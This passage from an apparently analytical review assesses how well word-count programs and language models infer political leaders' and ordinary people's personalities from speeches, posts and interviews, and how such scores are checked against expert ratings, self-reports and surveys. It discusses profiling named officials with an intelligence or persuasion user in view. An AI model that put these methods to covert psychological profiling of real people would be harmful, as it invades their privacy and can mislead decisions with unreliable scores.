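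PsyCL also names the members of its norm group, which earlier researchers seldom did. Kesgin and McCormick (2025), in *Introducing the American Women Political Leaders’ Operational Codes Dataset*, complain that most norm groups are reported with a headcount but no names, and that the known members are overwhelmingly men. PsyCL's members are also mostly Western. Kesgin and McCormick built a new norm group from 563 prepared speeches by 52 women who had held national office in the United States. These women scored higher on P-4 than the existing norm groups. Kesgin and McCormick suggest that this is because only the most ambitious and qualified women overcome the barriers to high office. Another possible explanation is that most of the 52 sat in Congress, and legislators may talk about their own side's work more than presidents do.

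That problem would be worse for many of the people a language model can now profile, because researchers built these methods mainly for heads of government talking about foreign policy. Central bankers, for example, hedge in public because markets react to incautious words, so they would probably all score as complex compared with presidents. An analyst would need a norm group of central bankers to learn anything about one of them.

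### Checking the scores against people

Hermann reports that agreement between trained coders ranged from 0.78 to 1.00 across the seven traits. That is good for a task that involves judgment, such as deciding whether a remark about a rival expresses distrust. Software is more consistent because it always gives the same text the same score, but it also repeats its mistakes. If the minister says "it is absolutely possible that I'm wrong", a simple word count gives her one point for complexity and one for simplicity, though she is plainly admitting doubt.

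So automated scores need checking against those of careful human readers, and the two can agree poorly. The complexity score from another popular word-counting program correlated at only 0.14 with experts' scores for a closely related trait. Young, who developed Profiler Plus, and Cassidy LoSasso compared the program's complexity scheme with human coding in *Faith Renewed* (2024). Journal editors now ask for more of this evidence, according to *Leadership Analysis and Influence Operations Laboratory (LA/IO)*, the University at Albany's description of the work of Young's research group.

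A human reader's scores for a speech may match the software's even if both are wrong about the leader. In the most direct test of accuracy, Hermann used text-based profiles of a set of leaders to predict, on rating scales, how each would behave as a leader. Journalists and former officials who had dealt with or observed those leaders rated them on the same scales. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.84 on average.

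This figure is extraordinary by Funder and Ozer's standards for psychology. But the comparison was not blind, because Hermann knew whose profile she was reading and may have known a good deal about how that leader behaved. The journalists and officials could draw on the same public reputation. Ruling out its influence would require predictions from someone who had seen only the seven numbers, without the leader's name.

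### Speechwriters

One objection to scoring a speech is that somebody else wrote it, so LTA researchers use interviews. This reduces the problem, but press officers also rehearse politicians for interviews, and a practised minister can answer almost any question with a prepared line.

Operational code researchers, by contrast, usually prefer prepared speeches. Schafer and Walker argue that these reveal more about a leader's beliefs than off-the-cuff remarks do. Leaders choose their speechwriters, approve the drafts and have to live with the policies their speeches announce. Kesgin and McCormick followed this practice and excluded interviews, debates and town halls.

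This disagreement matters because prepared and spontaneous remarks can produce different scores. In 2000, Schafer and Scott Crichlow compared Bill Clinton's prepared and spontaneous remarks and found that some of his operational code scores differed between the two. An analyst who compares one leader's speeches with another's interviews may therefore mistake a difference between speeches and interviews for a difference between the leaders. AI drafting adds another author to speeches, besides the leader and any speechwriters.

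Walker and colleagues accept much of the objection and reinterpret the scores. They treat Israeli prime ministers as "focal actors", whose public statements may express what a coalition or the whole state has agreed on. This is a reasonable way to study a country's foreign policy, but it is less useful for learning how one prime minister differs from the colleagues who helped settle the text.

### Public and private words

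Leaders may also say one thing to the public and another to their advisers. Few record their private conversations, but Saddam Hussein did, and American forces found thousands of his recordings after invading Iraq in 2003. Political scientists used Profiler Plus to compare 58,000 words he spoke in private with 330,000 words from his public speeches and interviews between 1977 and 2000.

They scored his public and private remarks on four measures: P-1, I-1, belief in control and complexity. They scored the remarks as a whole and separately for what he said about the United States, Iran and Israel, which made sixteen comparisons. His public and private scores fell on the same side of the average for world leaders in thirteen comparisons. They were within one standard deviation of each other in thirteen as well.

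That tolerance is generous. If scores follow a normal curve, two leaders picked at random would land on the same side of the average half the time and within one standard deviation of each other 52% of the time. Saddam's scores matched each other 81% of the time, clearly more often than two random leaders' scores would. The sixteen comparisons overlap, however, so they provide less evidence than sixteen separate tests would.

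His hostility was much the same in both settings. The main difference was in complexity, which was low by world standards in public and high in private. A profiler with only the speeches would have described him as a black-and-white thinker. In public he also portrayed the United States as more hostile, and claimed more influence over Israel, than he did in private. Even the recordings may not show what he believed, because he may have been performing for his ministers too.

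President Kennedy taped many of his White House meetings, leaving a record of what he said in private. Jonathan Renshon compared Kennedy's public and private words in 2009 and concluded that public statements can reveal private beliefs. But during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Kennedy's scores differed between public and private sources, and his private words early in the crisis scored as belligerent. Kaarbo (2018), in *Personality and International Politics*, notes that a leader's personality may matter most when a situation is uncertain and a few people at the top make the decision. A secret crisis meets both conditions, but it also gives leaders the strongest reasons to hide what they think.

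Even in public, leaders face more than one audience. Kesgin (2019), in *Turkey's Erdoğan*, asked whether the Turkish leader shows different traits to voters at home and to foreigners. Researchers usually mix audiences so that their effects average out. Defenders of the method add that the public personality may be the one that matters, since leaders have to act in public and answer for what they said there. That is a fair argument when forecasting official policy, but someone planning a private conversation with a leader would still want to know how that leader talks off the record.

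### New offices and new circumstances

If a score describes a person, it should stay about the same when that person changes jobs. Cuhadar and colleagues tested this with three Turkish politicians, Turgut Özal, Süleyman Demirel and Abdullah Gül, who each served as prime minister and later as president. Gül also served as foreign minister. At the time, the prime minister ran the government and the president's role was more ceremonial. The researchers scored each man separately in each office, using spontaneous remarks about foreign policy, mainly from interviews. Three of the seven traits appear here.

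| Leader and office | Interviews | Belief in control | Complexity | Task focus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Özal, prime minister | 29 | 0.391 | 0.664 | 0.676 |
| Özal, president | 44 | 0.357 | 0.642 | 0.644 |
| Demirel, prime minister | 64 | 0.369 | 0.598 | 0.627 |
| Demirel, president | 77 | 0.346 | 0.579 | 0.579 |
| Gül, prime minister | 11 | 0.338 | 0.540 | 0.796 |
| Gül, foreign minister | 20 | 0.361 | 0.591 | 0.704 |
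| Gül, president | 40 | 0.268 | 0.580 | 0.660 |

Cuhadar and colleagues compared seven traits in three men as prime minister and as president, making 21 comparisons. Only two differences were statistically significant, even at the lenient 10% level, and chance alone would produce about two. But both were falls in task focus, and the researchers had predicted that presidents would talk less about tasks and more about relationships. Özal's task focus also fell, but not significantly. They conclude that leaders' traits are fairly resistant to a change of role.

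The samples were too small to establish much more than that. Gül was prime minister for less than four months, and the sample includes only eleven interviews from that time. His score for belief in control fell by 0.07 between that office and the presidency, which is more than the standard deviation among world leaders, but the fall was not statistically significant. With so little text, that result is only weak evidence that nothing changed.

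Sorting leaders into types also makes small changes look bigger. Demirel's complexity score fell from 0.598 to 0.579, about a third of a standard deviation and not statistically significant. But the fall took him below the world average of 0.59, so he was classed as "closed" to information instead of "open." Together with the drop in task focus, this changed his type from "actively independent" to "evangelistic."

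Other leaders have changed by different amounts. Cuhadar and colleagues cite earlier work in which Jimmy Carter's complexity stayed high throughout his presidency while Clinton's declined. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, three of George W. Bush's ten operational code scores changed significantly, though Renshon described the code as a whole as relatively stable. Hermann's explanation is that some people adapt to their surroundings more than others, and that this adaptability is part of their personality. That may well be true, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because both steady and changing scores fit it.

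Cuhadar and colleagues made the idea testable by predicting in advance that leaders who respect constraints, are open to information or think in complex ways would adapt more to a new role. Özal was the most complex thinker of the three leaders studied and was open to information, yet none of his changes was significant. But he also challenged constraints, and leaders who do so were expected to change less. A sample of three leaders is too small to show which prediction is right.

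A leader's scores can also change with events while the leader stays in the same job. Walker and colleagues grouped the speeches of Ariel Sharon, Ehud Olmert and Benjamin Netanyahu by quarter and compared them with terrorist attacks on Israel. In quarters with more attacks, the prime ministers described their own side's actions in more hostile terms. Ten more deaths were associated with a fall of about 0.04 in I-1. Walker and colleagues were surprised to find no clear effect on P-1 or P-4.

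They found a much stronger link between P-1 and distrust, one of Hermann's traits. Prime ministers who scored as more distrustful also saw the world as more hostile. This agreement between two separate methods is less reassuring because both were applied to the same speeches. A prime minister who spends a speech condemning Hamas will score higher on distrust and lower on P-1, since the same sentences count towards both. Scoring one set of speeches for distrust and a different set for P-1 would give better evidence.

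Cuhadar and colleagues argue that stable traits give more confidence in the method. Stability counts against the idea that a leader's words depend only on the office, but it doesn't establish that the words mean what Hermann takes them to mean. For example, someone who picked up the habit of saying "absolutely" at school will score as a simple thinker in every office they hold.

### Translation

Many leaders do not speak English in public, and the standard coding schemes were written for English. Researchers have therefore scored many leaders in translation, as Cuhadar and colleagues did for part of their Turkish material. This assumes that translation preserves the evidence of each trait, which is a strong assumption for some traits. A translator who renders a mild Turkish expression as "certainly" rather than "I suppose" changes the speaker's complexity score, and may make the same choice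 throughout hundreds of speeches.

The norm groups include both native English speakers and leaders whose words were translated, so translation errors can affect the averages used for comparison. These errors may matter less when every leader in a comparison has gone through the same translation.

The alternative is to write coding schemes for other languages. *Coding in Tongues*, a 2020 collection of short papers by Klaus Brummer, Young and colleagues, made the case for this, and researchers now have operational code schemes for Turkish and Arabic. Young's laboratory is developing LTA schemes for Russian, Arabic and Mandarin. It expects more accurate profiles, and far more text to build them from, because most of what a foreign leader says is never translated into English. It also says that machine translation doesn't yet capture implicit meaning.

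However, a Russian coding scheme needs a Russian norm group. If changing the coding rules within English could move average complexity from 0.45 to 0.59, there is no reason to expect a Russian word list to produce scores on the English scale.

### Language models as coders

A language model can read a sentence in context and in its original language, which should help with both phrases like "absolutely possible" and translation. In *Measuring Politicians’ Public Personality Traits Using Computational Text Analysis*, Birkenmaier and Lechner (2025) tested how much this helps. They collected interviews, Facebook posts and parliamentary speeches by 46 leading German politicians and looked for sentences that signalled either agency (assertiveness and a will to lead) or communion (empathy and compassion).

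Three people first labelled 1,000 sentences by hand. Their agreement was moderate, between 0.70 and 0.78 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The researchers then compared several kinds of program with human labels using F1, a measure that rises as a program finds more of the right sentences and picks fewer wrong ones. The best language model, DeepSeek-V3, scored 0.77, and GPT-4o scored 0.76. An older method that learns from word frequencies scored 0.63 at best. The small model Llama 3-8B did no better than that, so the large models' advantage did not extend to all language models.

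The test was easier than scoring real speech, because sentences with no sign of either trait made up only a third or a half of the test sets, compared with 89% to 94% of the sentences that the annotators had first labelled. When a trait is rare, even a fairly accurate model can produce more false positives than correct flags. If 60 in 1,000 sentences signal a trait, a model that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the rest will flag 48 sentences correctly and 94 wrongly. This problem may have affected the German results. Human annotators found communion in about 7% of sentences, even when they included weak signals, while DeepSeek-V3 found it in around 6% to 19%, depending on the party. The annotators and the model scored different sets of sentences, so this is only weak evidence.

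Birkenmaier and Lechner treat the differences between parties as evidence that their measure works. Politicians from the Left party signalled the most communion, followed by the Greens and the Social Democrats, as earlier research would suggest. But left-wing politicians also talk more about poverty and welfare, and sentences on those subjects may sound compassionate whoever says them. A score that tracks party this closely may add little to a profile of someone whose party is already known.

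Birkenmaier and Lechner aim to capture what voters see, and do not claim to measure inner personality. They say nobody can determine how much of a statement comes from the politician's character and how much from deliberate self-presentation, and that their purpose doesn't require it. But the difference is very important for predicting what a politician will do when voters aren't watching.

They drew their party comparison from DeepSeek-V3 alone, because it had performed best. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) re-examines that choice as one of its case studies in multiverse analysis, which means repeating a study with every reasonable alternative method to see whether the result holds. Doing this routinely for profiles would be sensible too, because two models' scores may both match human labels fairly well and still differ for a particular politician. Someone using only one model would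 not see that difference.

None of this measures how closely language models agree with the older scores, since agency and communion are not among Hermann's traits. *Populism Meets AI* (2025) addresses a related problem, using language models to score populism in leaders' speeches. The main existing database relies on human graders for this task. A direct test would give the same interviews to Profiler Plus, trained human coders and a language model. The goal would not simply be high agreement with Profiler Plus, because a model that accounts for the meaning of "absolutely possible" should score it differently from a word count.

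One clear advantage of dictionaries is that they cannot recognise the speaker. Even with the name removed, a language model may identify a famous president from a single phrase and score him on his reputation rather than the speech. Researchers could check for this by having someone paraphrase the speech, or by giving the model equally long texts from little-known politicians.

Young and researchers at Xiamen University in China are using the older methods to evaluate language models. According to the University at Albany, their Digital Presidents project has models imitate national presidents, then uses LTA and operational code scores, among other measures, to judge how faithful the imitations are. Such a test could detect a model that doesn't sound like the president, but it wouldn't show whether a model that does would make the same decisions.

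## Ratings of named politicians by experts, voters, themselves and models

Researchers can compare scores from word counts and language models with ratings of the same politicians by experts, voters and the politicians themselves. But if two experts disagree about how conscientious a finance minister is, no model can match both, so the quality of the ratings limits what researchers can learn from the comparison.

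### How far experts agree

Joly and Hofmans (2023), in *How Reliable Are Personality Judgments by Political Experts?*, studied ratings of Donald Trump, a politician on whom experts had ample material. In April 2018 they asked eleven Belgian journalists and academics who regularly commented on American politics to rate him, and seven did so using the NEO-FFI, a 60-question Big Five questionnaire. The Belgians had the advantage of never having voted in American elections or worked for an American party.

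The measure of agreement was Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised it, recommends an alpha of at least 0.80, or at least 0.667 for tentative conclusions.

| Trait | Agreement (α) | Facet with most agreement | Facet with least agreement |
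|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 0.71 | Non-antagonism, 0.82 | Prosocial orientation, 0.40 |
| Extraversion | 0.53 | Sociability, 0.71 | Activity, 0.03 |
| Openness | 0.47 | Intellectual interests, 0.91 | Unconventionality, 0.36 |
| Neuroticism | 0.47 | Self-reproach, 0.62 | Negative affect, 0.16 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.31 | Dependability, 0.42 | Goal-striving, 0.14 |

Only agreeableness passed even the lower threshold, but some of the lowest alphas exaggerate how much the experts disagreed. Their answers on activity averaged 4.04 out of 5 and varied little, so most of them evidently thought Trump was energetic. Alpha is still close to zero because it compares the experts' disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance, which is also small when all four activity questions draw similar answers. The published figures imply that the experts' answers to the same question had a standard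 deviation of roughly 0.7 points for activity, 0.9 for agreeableness and 1.1 for conscientiousness. The experts did disagree about his conscientiousness, one of the traits a user of a profile would most want to know about.

Joly and Hofmans suggest that experts agree most about traits that get a lot of media attention, since few of them see a president's everyday behaviour. They also note that the average of several experts' ratings is more reliable than one expert's rating. Experts might, they add, agree on how Trump compares with other politicians even if they use the scale differently, but a study of Trump alone can't test that.

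*The Electoral Success of Angels and Demons* (Nai, 2019) uses average ratings from more than 1,000 experts, about 18 per election, for 122 candidates in 55 national elections between June 2016 and March 2018. Candidates did better at the polls if experts rated them high on conscientiousness, openness and psychopathy (callousness and impulsiveness within the normal range), and worse if experts rated them as extraverted. Nai describes the ratings as candidates' "personality reputation" and leaves open how far they reflect the candidates' actual personalities.

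Reputation may be enough to explain votes, because voters also know candidates mainly by reputation. It is less clear that reputation is enough to predict what a minister will do in a closed meeting. Knowing the result of an election may also influence experts' ratings, because they may remember the winner's campaign as more disciplined than it seemed at the time.

*Personality on the Hill* comes closer to first-hand knowledge, because the experts who rated its 87 US senators were Senate insiders. The paper also looks for links between the ratings and ten aspects of senators' behaviour. Senators are good subjects for this because a single senator can hold up a bill. But an insider who has watched a senator hold up bills for years will probably rate that senator as disagreeable, and the rating will then "predict" the obstruction it was based on. A fairer test would use ratings made before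 the behaviour.

### Raters' own politics

People tend to rate politicians' personalities in line with their own political views. Researchers have found this repeatedly among voters, according to Joly and Hofmans, but disagree about experts. In one comparison of ratings of Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, experts showed the bias as well as the public. In another study of Trump, ideology influenced experts' ratings less than laypeople's, and Dutch experts described him more consistently whatever their own preferences.

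Birkenmaier and Lechner point out that supporters may call a politician bold for the same behaviour that opponents call reckless. Averaging the ratings does not solve this problem. If the minister's supporters rate her agreeableness at 4 out of 5 and her opponents rate it at 2, a model that answered 3 would be scored as perfectly accurate, even though neither group gave that rating. If most of the available experts lean the same way politically, the average will also make one party's politicians look nicer than the other's, and a model could match it just by knowing each politician's party. Researchers could at least report a model's agreement with left-wing and right-wing raters separately.

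### Politicians' ratings of themselves

In *Who Are the “Dark” Politicians?*, Maier, Dian and Oschatz (2022) surveyed candidates after six German state elections in 2021 and 2022 about traits they might prefer to hide. The questionnaire had six statements, such as "I want my rivals to fail", covering spitefulness, narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. The 1,632 usable responses averaged 2.50 on a scale from 1 to 5.

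Maier and colleagues doubt that the candidates were hiding much, because the candidates scored about 0.5 to 0.7 points higher than a sample of German students. But the students had answered different questionnaires about the same kind of traits, so the comparison is loose. The researchers also compare the candidates with 49 leading politicians from 22 countries, whom experts had rated at 2.6 on average, and say the candidates scored somewhat lower. However, the experts used a scale from 0 to 4, so their average is equivalent to 3.6 on a scale from 1 to 5, more than a full point above what the German candidates reported. Leading politicians may have darker personalities than state candidates, experts may rate politicians too harshly, or candidates may rate themselves too favorably. Telling these explanations apart would require self-ratings and expert ratings of the same people.

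The survey is also least informative about the people an intelligence service would most want to profile. Of the candidates contacted, 43.5% took part, and sitting members of parliament were less likely to respond than other candidates. Of the respondents, 38% had run for small parties with no seats. Maier and colleagues asked candidates to fill in the form themselves but could not check whether staff had done it.

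Short questionnaires are also imprecise. The dark-trait scale has a reliability of 0.67 and a standard deviation of 0.70, so the standard error of one candidate's score is

0.70 × √(1 − 0.67) ≈ 0.40

A candidate who scores 2.5 could easily have a long-run score anywhere from 1.7 to 3.3, a range that includes about three-quarters of all candidates' scores. The same survey's measure of honesty and humility had a reliability of 0.40. Even if a model rated that trait perfectly, its ratings would correlate with the survey's measure at only about √0.40, or 0.63. A low correlation with politicians' self-ratings is therefore weak evidence that a model is inaccurate.

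### Traits from floor speeches

When researchers sent personality questionnaires to American state legislators, between 17% and 26% responded. Ramey, Klingler and Hollibaugh (2015), in *Talking Heads*, concluded that questionnaires would miss most members of Congress and that those who replied might answer strategically, so they estimated Big Five traits from House floor speeches instead.

Ramey and colleagues ran a computer program on the speeches of House members from 1996 to 2014, one year at a time. Other researchers had trained the program on student essays and recorded conversations from people who had taken personality tests. It counts features such as first-person pronouns and six-letter words, then predicts trait scores from the counts.

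They then offered a correction for the effect of a particular year's work on a member's score. A member who spends a year co-sponsoring bills will use cooperative language and may look agreeable. If researchers used that year's score to predict co-sponsorship, they would be predicting the behaviour from itself. The correction replaces each year's score with the average of the member's scores from other years. A member who scores 4.0, 4.2 and 5.0 over three years therefore gets 4.1 for the last one.

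For members who spoke more than about 5,000 words in a year, the margin of error was usually 0.15 or less on a seven-point scale. That is precise, but it covers only the variation between samples of a member's sentences, not any error in how the program interprets them.

The evidence that the scores measure personality is weaker. House members and the essay writers used the word categories in similar proportions, with a correlation of 0.99, but so would nearly any two collections of English, because some categories, such as pronouns, are always much more common than others, such as swear words. The rank correlation, which gives less weight to the very common categories, was 0.72. The trait scores were related to ideology in broadly the expected directions without duplicating it, and Ramey and colleagues report that speechwriters did not account for the results. The scores also predicted which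 members answered surveys, and conscientiousness was related to the kinds of bills members proposed.

None of these checks compares a member's score with the member's own answers or with the opinion of someone who knew them. Birkenmaier and Lechner also object that nobody had tested the program on political text labelled by human readers. Ramey and colleagues themselves treat the scores as what members reveal in public, possibly for strategic reasons, and take no position on whether the scores capture sincere personality.

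The later version, *Measuring Elite Personality Using Speech*, presents the link between speech scores and survey response as evidence that text is a better source than surveys. The link shows that certain personalities avoid surveys, and so bias the results, only if the speech scores measure personality. If the scores partly reflect how senior or busy a member is, that could explain why they predict who returns a questionnaire.

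### What a model can learn from a name

Language models can rate personalities without being given speeches to analyse. In a study published in 2024, 600 people rated the personalities of 226 public figures on a ten-question Big Five form, and GPT-4 rated the same figures without any examples or feedback. Its ratings correlated with the average human ratings at 0.76 to 0.87, depending on the trait, and did better than those of models trained specifically for the task.

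A companion study with the older GPT-3 helps show where such accuracy comes from. GPT-3 represents each name as a long list of numbers, called an embedding, which reflects how the name appears in its training text. The researchers fitted a simple formula to predict the public's ratings from these numbers, then tested it on people left out of the fitting. Its predictions correlated with the actual ratings at 0.78 to 0.88. The formula's only input was the embedding, so its predictions drew on years of coverage of each person rather than on any particular speech or decision.

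Much of this was probably about whether people liked someone. When the researchers controlled for likability and demographics, the correlations fell to between 0.53 and 0.70. An invented example shows how the control works. Suppose the model's agreeableness scores and the public's correlate at 0.83, and each correlates at 0.7 with how well liked the person is. The correlation that remains among equally liked people is

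(0.83 − 0.7 × 0.7) / (1 − 0.7²) ≈ 0.67

Likability alone would have produced a correlation of 0.49 between the two sets of scores, even if the model knew nothing else about anyone.

The remaining correlation is still substantial, so GPT-3's ratings reflected more than popularity. The published figures are corrected for attenuation, meaning they estimate the correlation if the human ratings had been perfectly reliable, and the uncorrected correlations were lower. Correlations also tend to be higher in a varied group than among similar people, so a result for public figures in general may overstate how well a model can tell one senator from another.

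These studies show that a model can reproduce what the public thinks of famous people, which is useful to a campaign manager who can't afford a poll. The ratings can't show whether the public is right. The results would be the same whether the model repeated what its training text says about someone (reputation recall) or inferred the person's character from their behaviour and reached the same conclusions as the public.

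Models do much worse when they have no reputation to draw on. For the private individuals in Zhu and colleagues' interviews, no correlation with self-reports exceeded 0.25. But the lack of a reputation isn't the only difference. The models' ratings were also compared with one person's short questionnaire, which is much noisier than an average over many raters.

### What a model can learn from the text

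Birkenmaier and Lechner scored German politicians' sentences individually. This leaves less room for a politician's reputation to affect the ratings, because the model has to find evidence in each sentence. They also applied their method to a German translation of the 2024 presidential debate between Donald Trump and Kamala Harris, expecting Trump to signal more agency and Harris more communion. Among the sentences that signalled either trait, 63% of Trump's signalled agency and 37% communion, compared with 41% and 59% of Harris's.

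This fits the two candidates' public images, so Birkenmaier and Lechner count it in the method's favour. But only about 10% of Trump's sentences signalled either trait, compared with 23% of Harris's. About 6% of all Trump's sentences signalled agency, compared with about 9% of Harris's, so by that count Harris was the more assertive speaker. Trump's sentences were shorter, which complicates the comparison, but the example shows how easily an analyst can choose the calculation that agrees with a politician's reputation.

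*Making Uncertainty Visible* tests the German results by repeating the analysis with 960 combinations of models, samples and statistical methods. In most combinations, politicians from left-wing parties signalled more communion. But when the sample was 300 sentences from each party, most estimates were too uncertain to rule out that party ideology and communion are unrelated. Some of this uncertainty is expected, because the sample had 2,100 sentences instead of 15,000.

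A more worrying problem is that some models returned no usable label for many sentences, and Teuken failed on more than half. These failures were unevenly spread across parties, which can create a difference between parties or hide a real one. The reanalysis left out DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, the two best models in the original study, on the grounds that their output can't be reproduced exactly, so it doesn't show whether the better models have the same problem.

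### Policy positions are easier to check

A model may be good at identifying a politician's policy positions, such as their views on nuclear power, but bad at identifying their personality traits, or the reverse. Positions are much easier to check because politicians state them openly, vote on them and sometimes report them in confidential surveys.

In *Speech-Based Measurement of Polarization Using Text-as-Data*, Engström, Axelsson and colleagues (2026) used seven surveys from between 1998 and 2022 that asked Swedish members of parliament what they thought of specific proposals on nuclear power, NATO, defence spending and refugees. For each member and proposal, a search program found the three most relevant passages from the member's speeches in the previous year. A language model then used these passages to judge what the member thought of the proposal, on the survey's scale from 1 (very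 good) to 5 (very bad). It could also answer that the speeches did not show the member's view.

Engström and colleagues averaged the answers by party, year and subject, which gave 212 pairs of averages to compare. GPT-4.1's averages had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the members' own answers and were off by about half a point. GPT-5-mini did nearly as well, at 0.87. Qwen3 and Mistral, two smaller models, did much worse, at 0.66 and 0.44. Rewording the prompt or reversing the order of the answers made little difference to the two GPT models' results.

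These are strong results for parties, but they don't validate a profile of any one member. Suppose half of the variation in members' answers is between parties and half is within them. If a model ignored the speeches and gave every member their party's average, its scores would correlate perfectly with the survey at party level. They would still correlate at 0.71 (√0.5) across individual members, but they could not tell members of the same party apart. Anyone profiling the finance minister already knows her party and needs to know how she differs from it. Engström and colleagues leave individual-level validation to future work.

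GPT-4.1 also scored the speeches higher than the members scored themselves, by 0.23 to 0.62 points depending on the party. Engström and colleagues interpret this as a sign that politicians take more extreme positions in public. But a higher score means more opposition to a proposal, so it would make a party that supports the proposal look more moderate. The average gap between the two furthest-apart parties was also slightly smaller in GPT-4.1's scores (2.76 points) than in the survey (2.88). Members may speak more often to attack proposals than to praise them, which could explain the higher scores.

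Other researchers ask models for political positions without supplying any text. Wu (2025), in *Large Language Models Can Be a Viable Substitute for Expert Political Surveys*, describes studies in which GPT models placed US senators on a scale from liberal to conservative, and one found a high correlation with scores based on their votes. Wu's own study applies the technique to 123 federal agencies. It asks a model which of two agencies people perceive as more liberal, and repeats this for all 7,503 possible pairs. A statistical model called Bradley–Terry then converts the answers into a score λ for each agency, so that

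log(probability that the model picks A / probability that it picks B) = λ_A − λ_B

If two agencies' scores differ by 1.1, the model should pick the one with the higher score about 75% of the time. Scores from three language models had correlations of 0.80 to 0.90 with a 2014 survey of federal executives.

Wu used the three models only to recall how people saw the agencies before the mass layoffs of 2025. Experts asked afterwards might be influenced by knowing which agencies had lost staff, but the models came out before the layoffs, so their scores reflect the agencies' earlier reputations. Wu therefore classes such scores, including those for senators, as much closer to measures of perception than of behaviour.

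The senators' scores match their votes, but that match provides little evidence about temperament. A model can estimate a senator's ideology score fairly closely from party alone. Two senators with identical voting records may respond very differently to flattery, pressure or a missed deadline.

### Separating recall from inference

A model that only recalls a minister's reputation for stubbornness may still predict her correctly, because she may well be stubborn. But the user could get the same information from a newspaper archive, and it is misleading when the reputation is out of date or the politician has cultivated it deliberately. Asking a second model for confirmation won't help much, because both will have learned from much the same coverage.

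One way to detect recall is to test models on obscure officials as well as famous politicians. A model that does much better on the famous ones, given equally long interviews, is probably drawing on its training data. The models' ratings would have to be compared with self-reports or colleagues' ratings, because the public doesn't know obscure officials well enough to rate them. Much of the necessary data already exists. Maier and colleagues have self-reports from hundreds of minor-party candidates, and Engström and colleagues can link individual members' speeches to their survey answers.

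A second option is to anonymise the transcripts. The model may still recognise the speaker, so researchers can ask it to guess who is speaking and report the accuracy of its ratings separately for speakers it fails to identify. Paraphrasing the text makes recognition harder, but it may also remove the hedges and outbursts that reveal someone's personality. A lower score on paraphrased text could mean that the model had been relying on recall or that the paraphrase removed real evidence.

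Putting the wrong name on a transcript may be more informative. Suppose a model rates the minister's agreeableness at 5 out of 7 based on an interview, but gives a 3 when the same interview carries the name of a famously combative colleague. Only the name changed, so the two-point drop comes from the colleague's reputation. Researchers can also keep the name and change the interview. If the rating then hardly moves, it depends little on what the person said.

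Yeste, Greco and colleagues (2026), in *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?*, come closest to this design. They took 1,075 posts on X by the leaders of Spain's three main parties, removed the identifying details and varied which leader they named as the speaker. A language model then read the posts while playing 791 fictional voters, each with assigned values. These simulated voters' judgments of the leaders reflected prior attitudes consistent with their assigned values. They ranked the leaders in the same order as real voters did in opinion polls, but the gaps between leaders were not the same size as in the polls.

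The experiment measures how simulated voters react to a politician, which is a different task from describing the politician's personality. But it suggests that when a model sees a politician's name, its answers reflect opinions that are not in the text. The same would probably happen if a profiler left a minister's name on her speeches. Nobody seems to have run the equivalent experiment with trait scores, although it would need little more than a set of transcripts and a few thousand calls to a model.

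Carefully chosen newer material offers another test. The speeches Engström and colleagues used all date from 2022 or earlier, so the GPT models may have learned about Swedish party positions from their training text as well as from the passages they were given. Changes over time hint at which source they relied on. A model that only repeated each party's general reputation would put the parties in roughly the right order but miss changes in how far apart they were. GPT-4.1 tracked the rise and fall of disagreement over refugees almost exactly, with a rank correlation of 0.96 across the seven surveys. The correlation was 0.21 for NATO and about zero for nuclear power, even though the model had ordered the parties almost perfectly on both subjects.

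Using only speeches given after a model's training ended would remove some of this doubt, but the training data would still include a famous politician's reputation. The best subjects are people who entered public life after the training ended, such as newly elected legislators. The model would have to work without web search, and colleagues would have to rate the newcomers before journalists had settled on a description of them.

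## Experiments on inferring ordinary people's personality from text

Students, patients and social media users are much more willing than politicians to fill in a personality questionnaire. Researchers can therefore have a model rate participants' Big Five traits from their writing or speech, then compare the ratings with the participants' own answers. The participants aren't famous, so the model can't rely on their reputations. The correlations range from slightly below zero to above 0.7, and anyone hoping to profile a minister needs to know why they vary so much.

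Heinrich Peters and Sandra Matz published an influential early test in 2024. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 people's Facebook posts from 2007 to 2012 and asked for trait ratings without showing the models any scored examples (zero-shot scoring). Earlier programs had needed training on many people's posts and questionnaires. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (Matšenas, Lello and colleagues, 2026) reports that the ratings correlated with self-reports at 0.29 to 0.33. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, and openness and extraversion were the easiest to infer.

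Newer models did no better on newer posts. *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models* (Marengo, Montag and Settanni, 2025) tested how well GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro could rate the personalities of 1,214 Italian Facebook users, most aged 18 to 25, from two years of activity. Each model rated each year's posts ten times. Even after averaging all the ratings, correlations with self-reports ranged from only 0.13 for neuroticism to 0.23 for extraversion.

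The study's abstract gives higher figures, 0.18 to 0.31, because they are corrected for attenuation, meaning each correlation is divided by the square root of the ten-question form's reliability. For agreeableness, the reliability was only 0.32, so the correction raises the correlation from 0.14 to 0.24, which is still low.

Agreement between the two models ranged from 0.58 to 0.83 depending on the trait, far higher than their agreement with the users, so here too a second model's agreement is weak evidence that a profile is right.

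### Streams of thought and video diaries

Wright and colleagues got better results from more personal material. They studied more than 160 people, some of whom recorded short daily video diaries while others talked at length about whatever was on their minds. Seven commercial models used the transcripts to predict how each person would answer personality questions. The average of the seven models' scores matched self-reports better than individual models' scores did. *Stories of Your Life as Others* (Wigler, Tsfasman and Matej Hrkalovic, 2026) gives the correlation for Wright's stream-of-thought transcripts as 0.415.

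At that level, a model has a 64% chance of correctly placing someone above or below average. The sample was also small. Even if all 160 people had supplied streams of thought, the 95% confidence interval for a single trait would run from about 0.28 to 0.54.

The models' scores also predicted people's emotions, stress and social behaviour, and whether they had received a mental health diagnosis or sought treatment. This is a valuable check because it doesn't rely on a personality questionnaire. But a person who describes a miserable day on video has already given the model information about their stress. Predicting the next month's behaviour from one month's diaries would be a harder test, and closer to what a profiler needs.

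Wright and colleagues did not test models against friends or family. They compared their correlations with published figures for how well other people's ratings match self-reports, and those figures come from different participants and questionnaires. The University of Michigan's announcement of the findings, *Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell*, discloses that there was no such test, but it also suggests that AI may understand people better than their close family and friends do.

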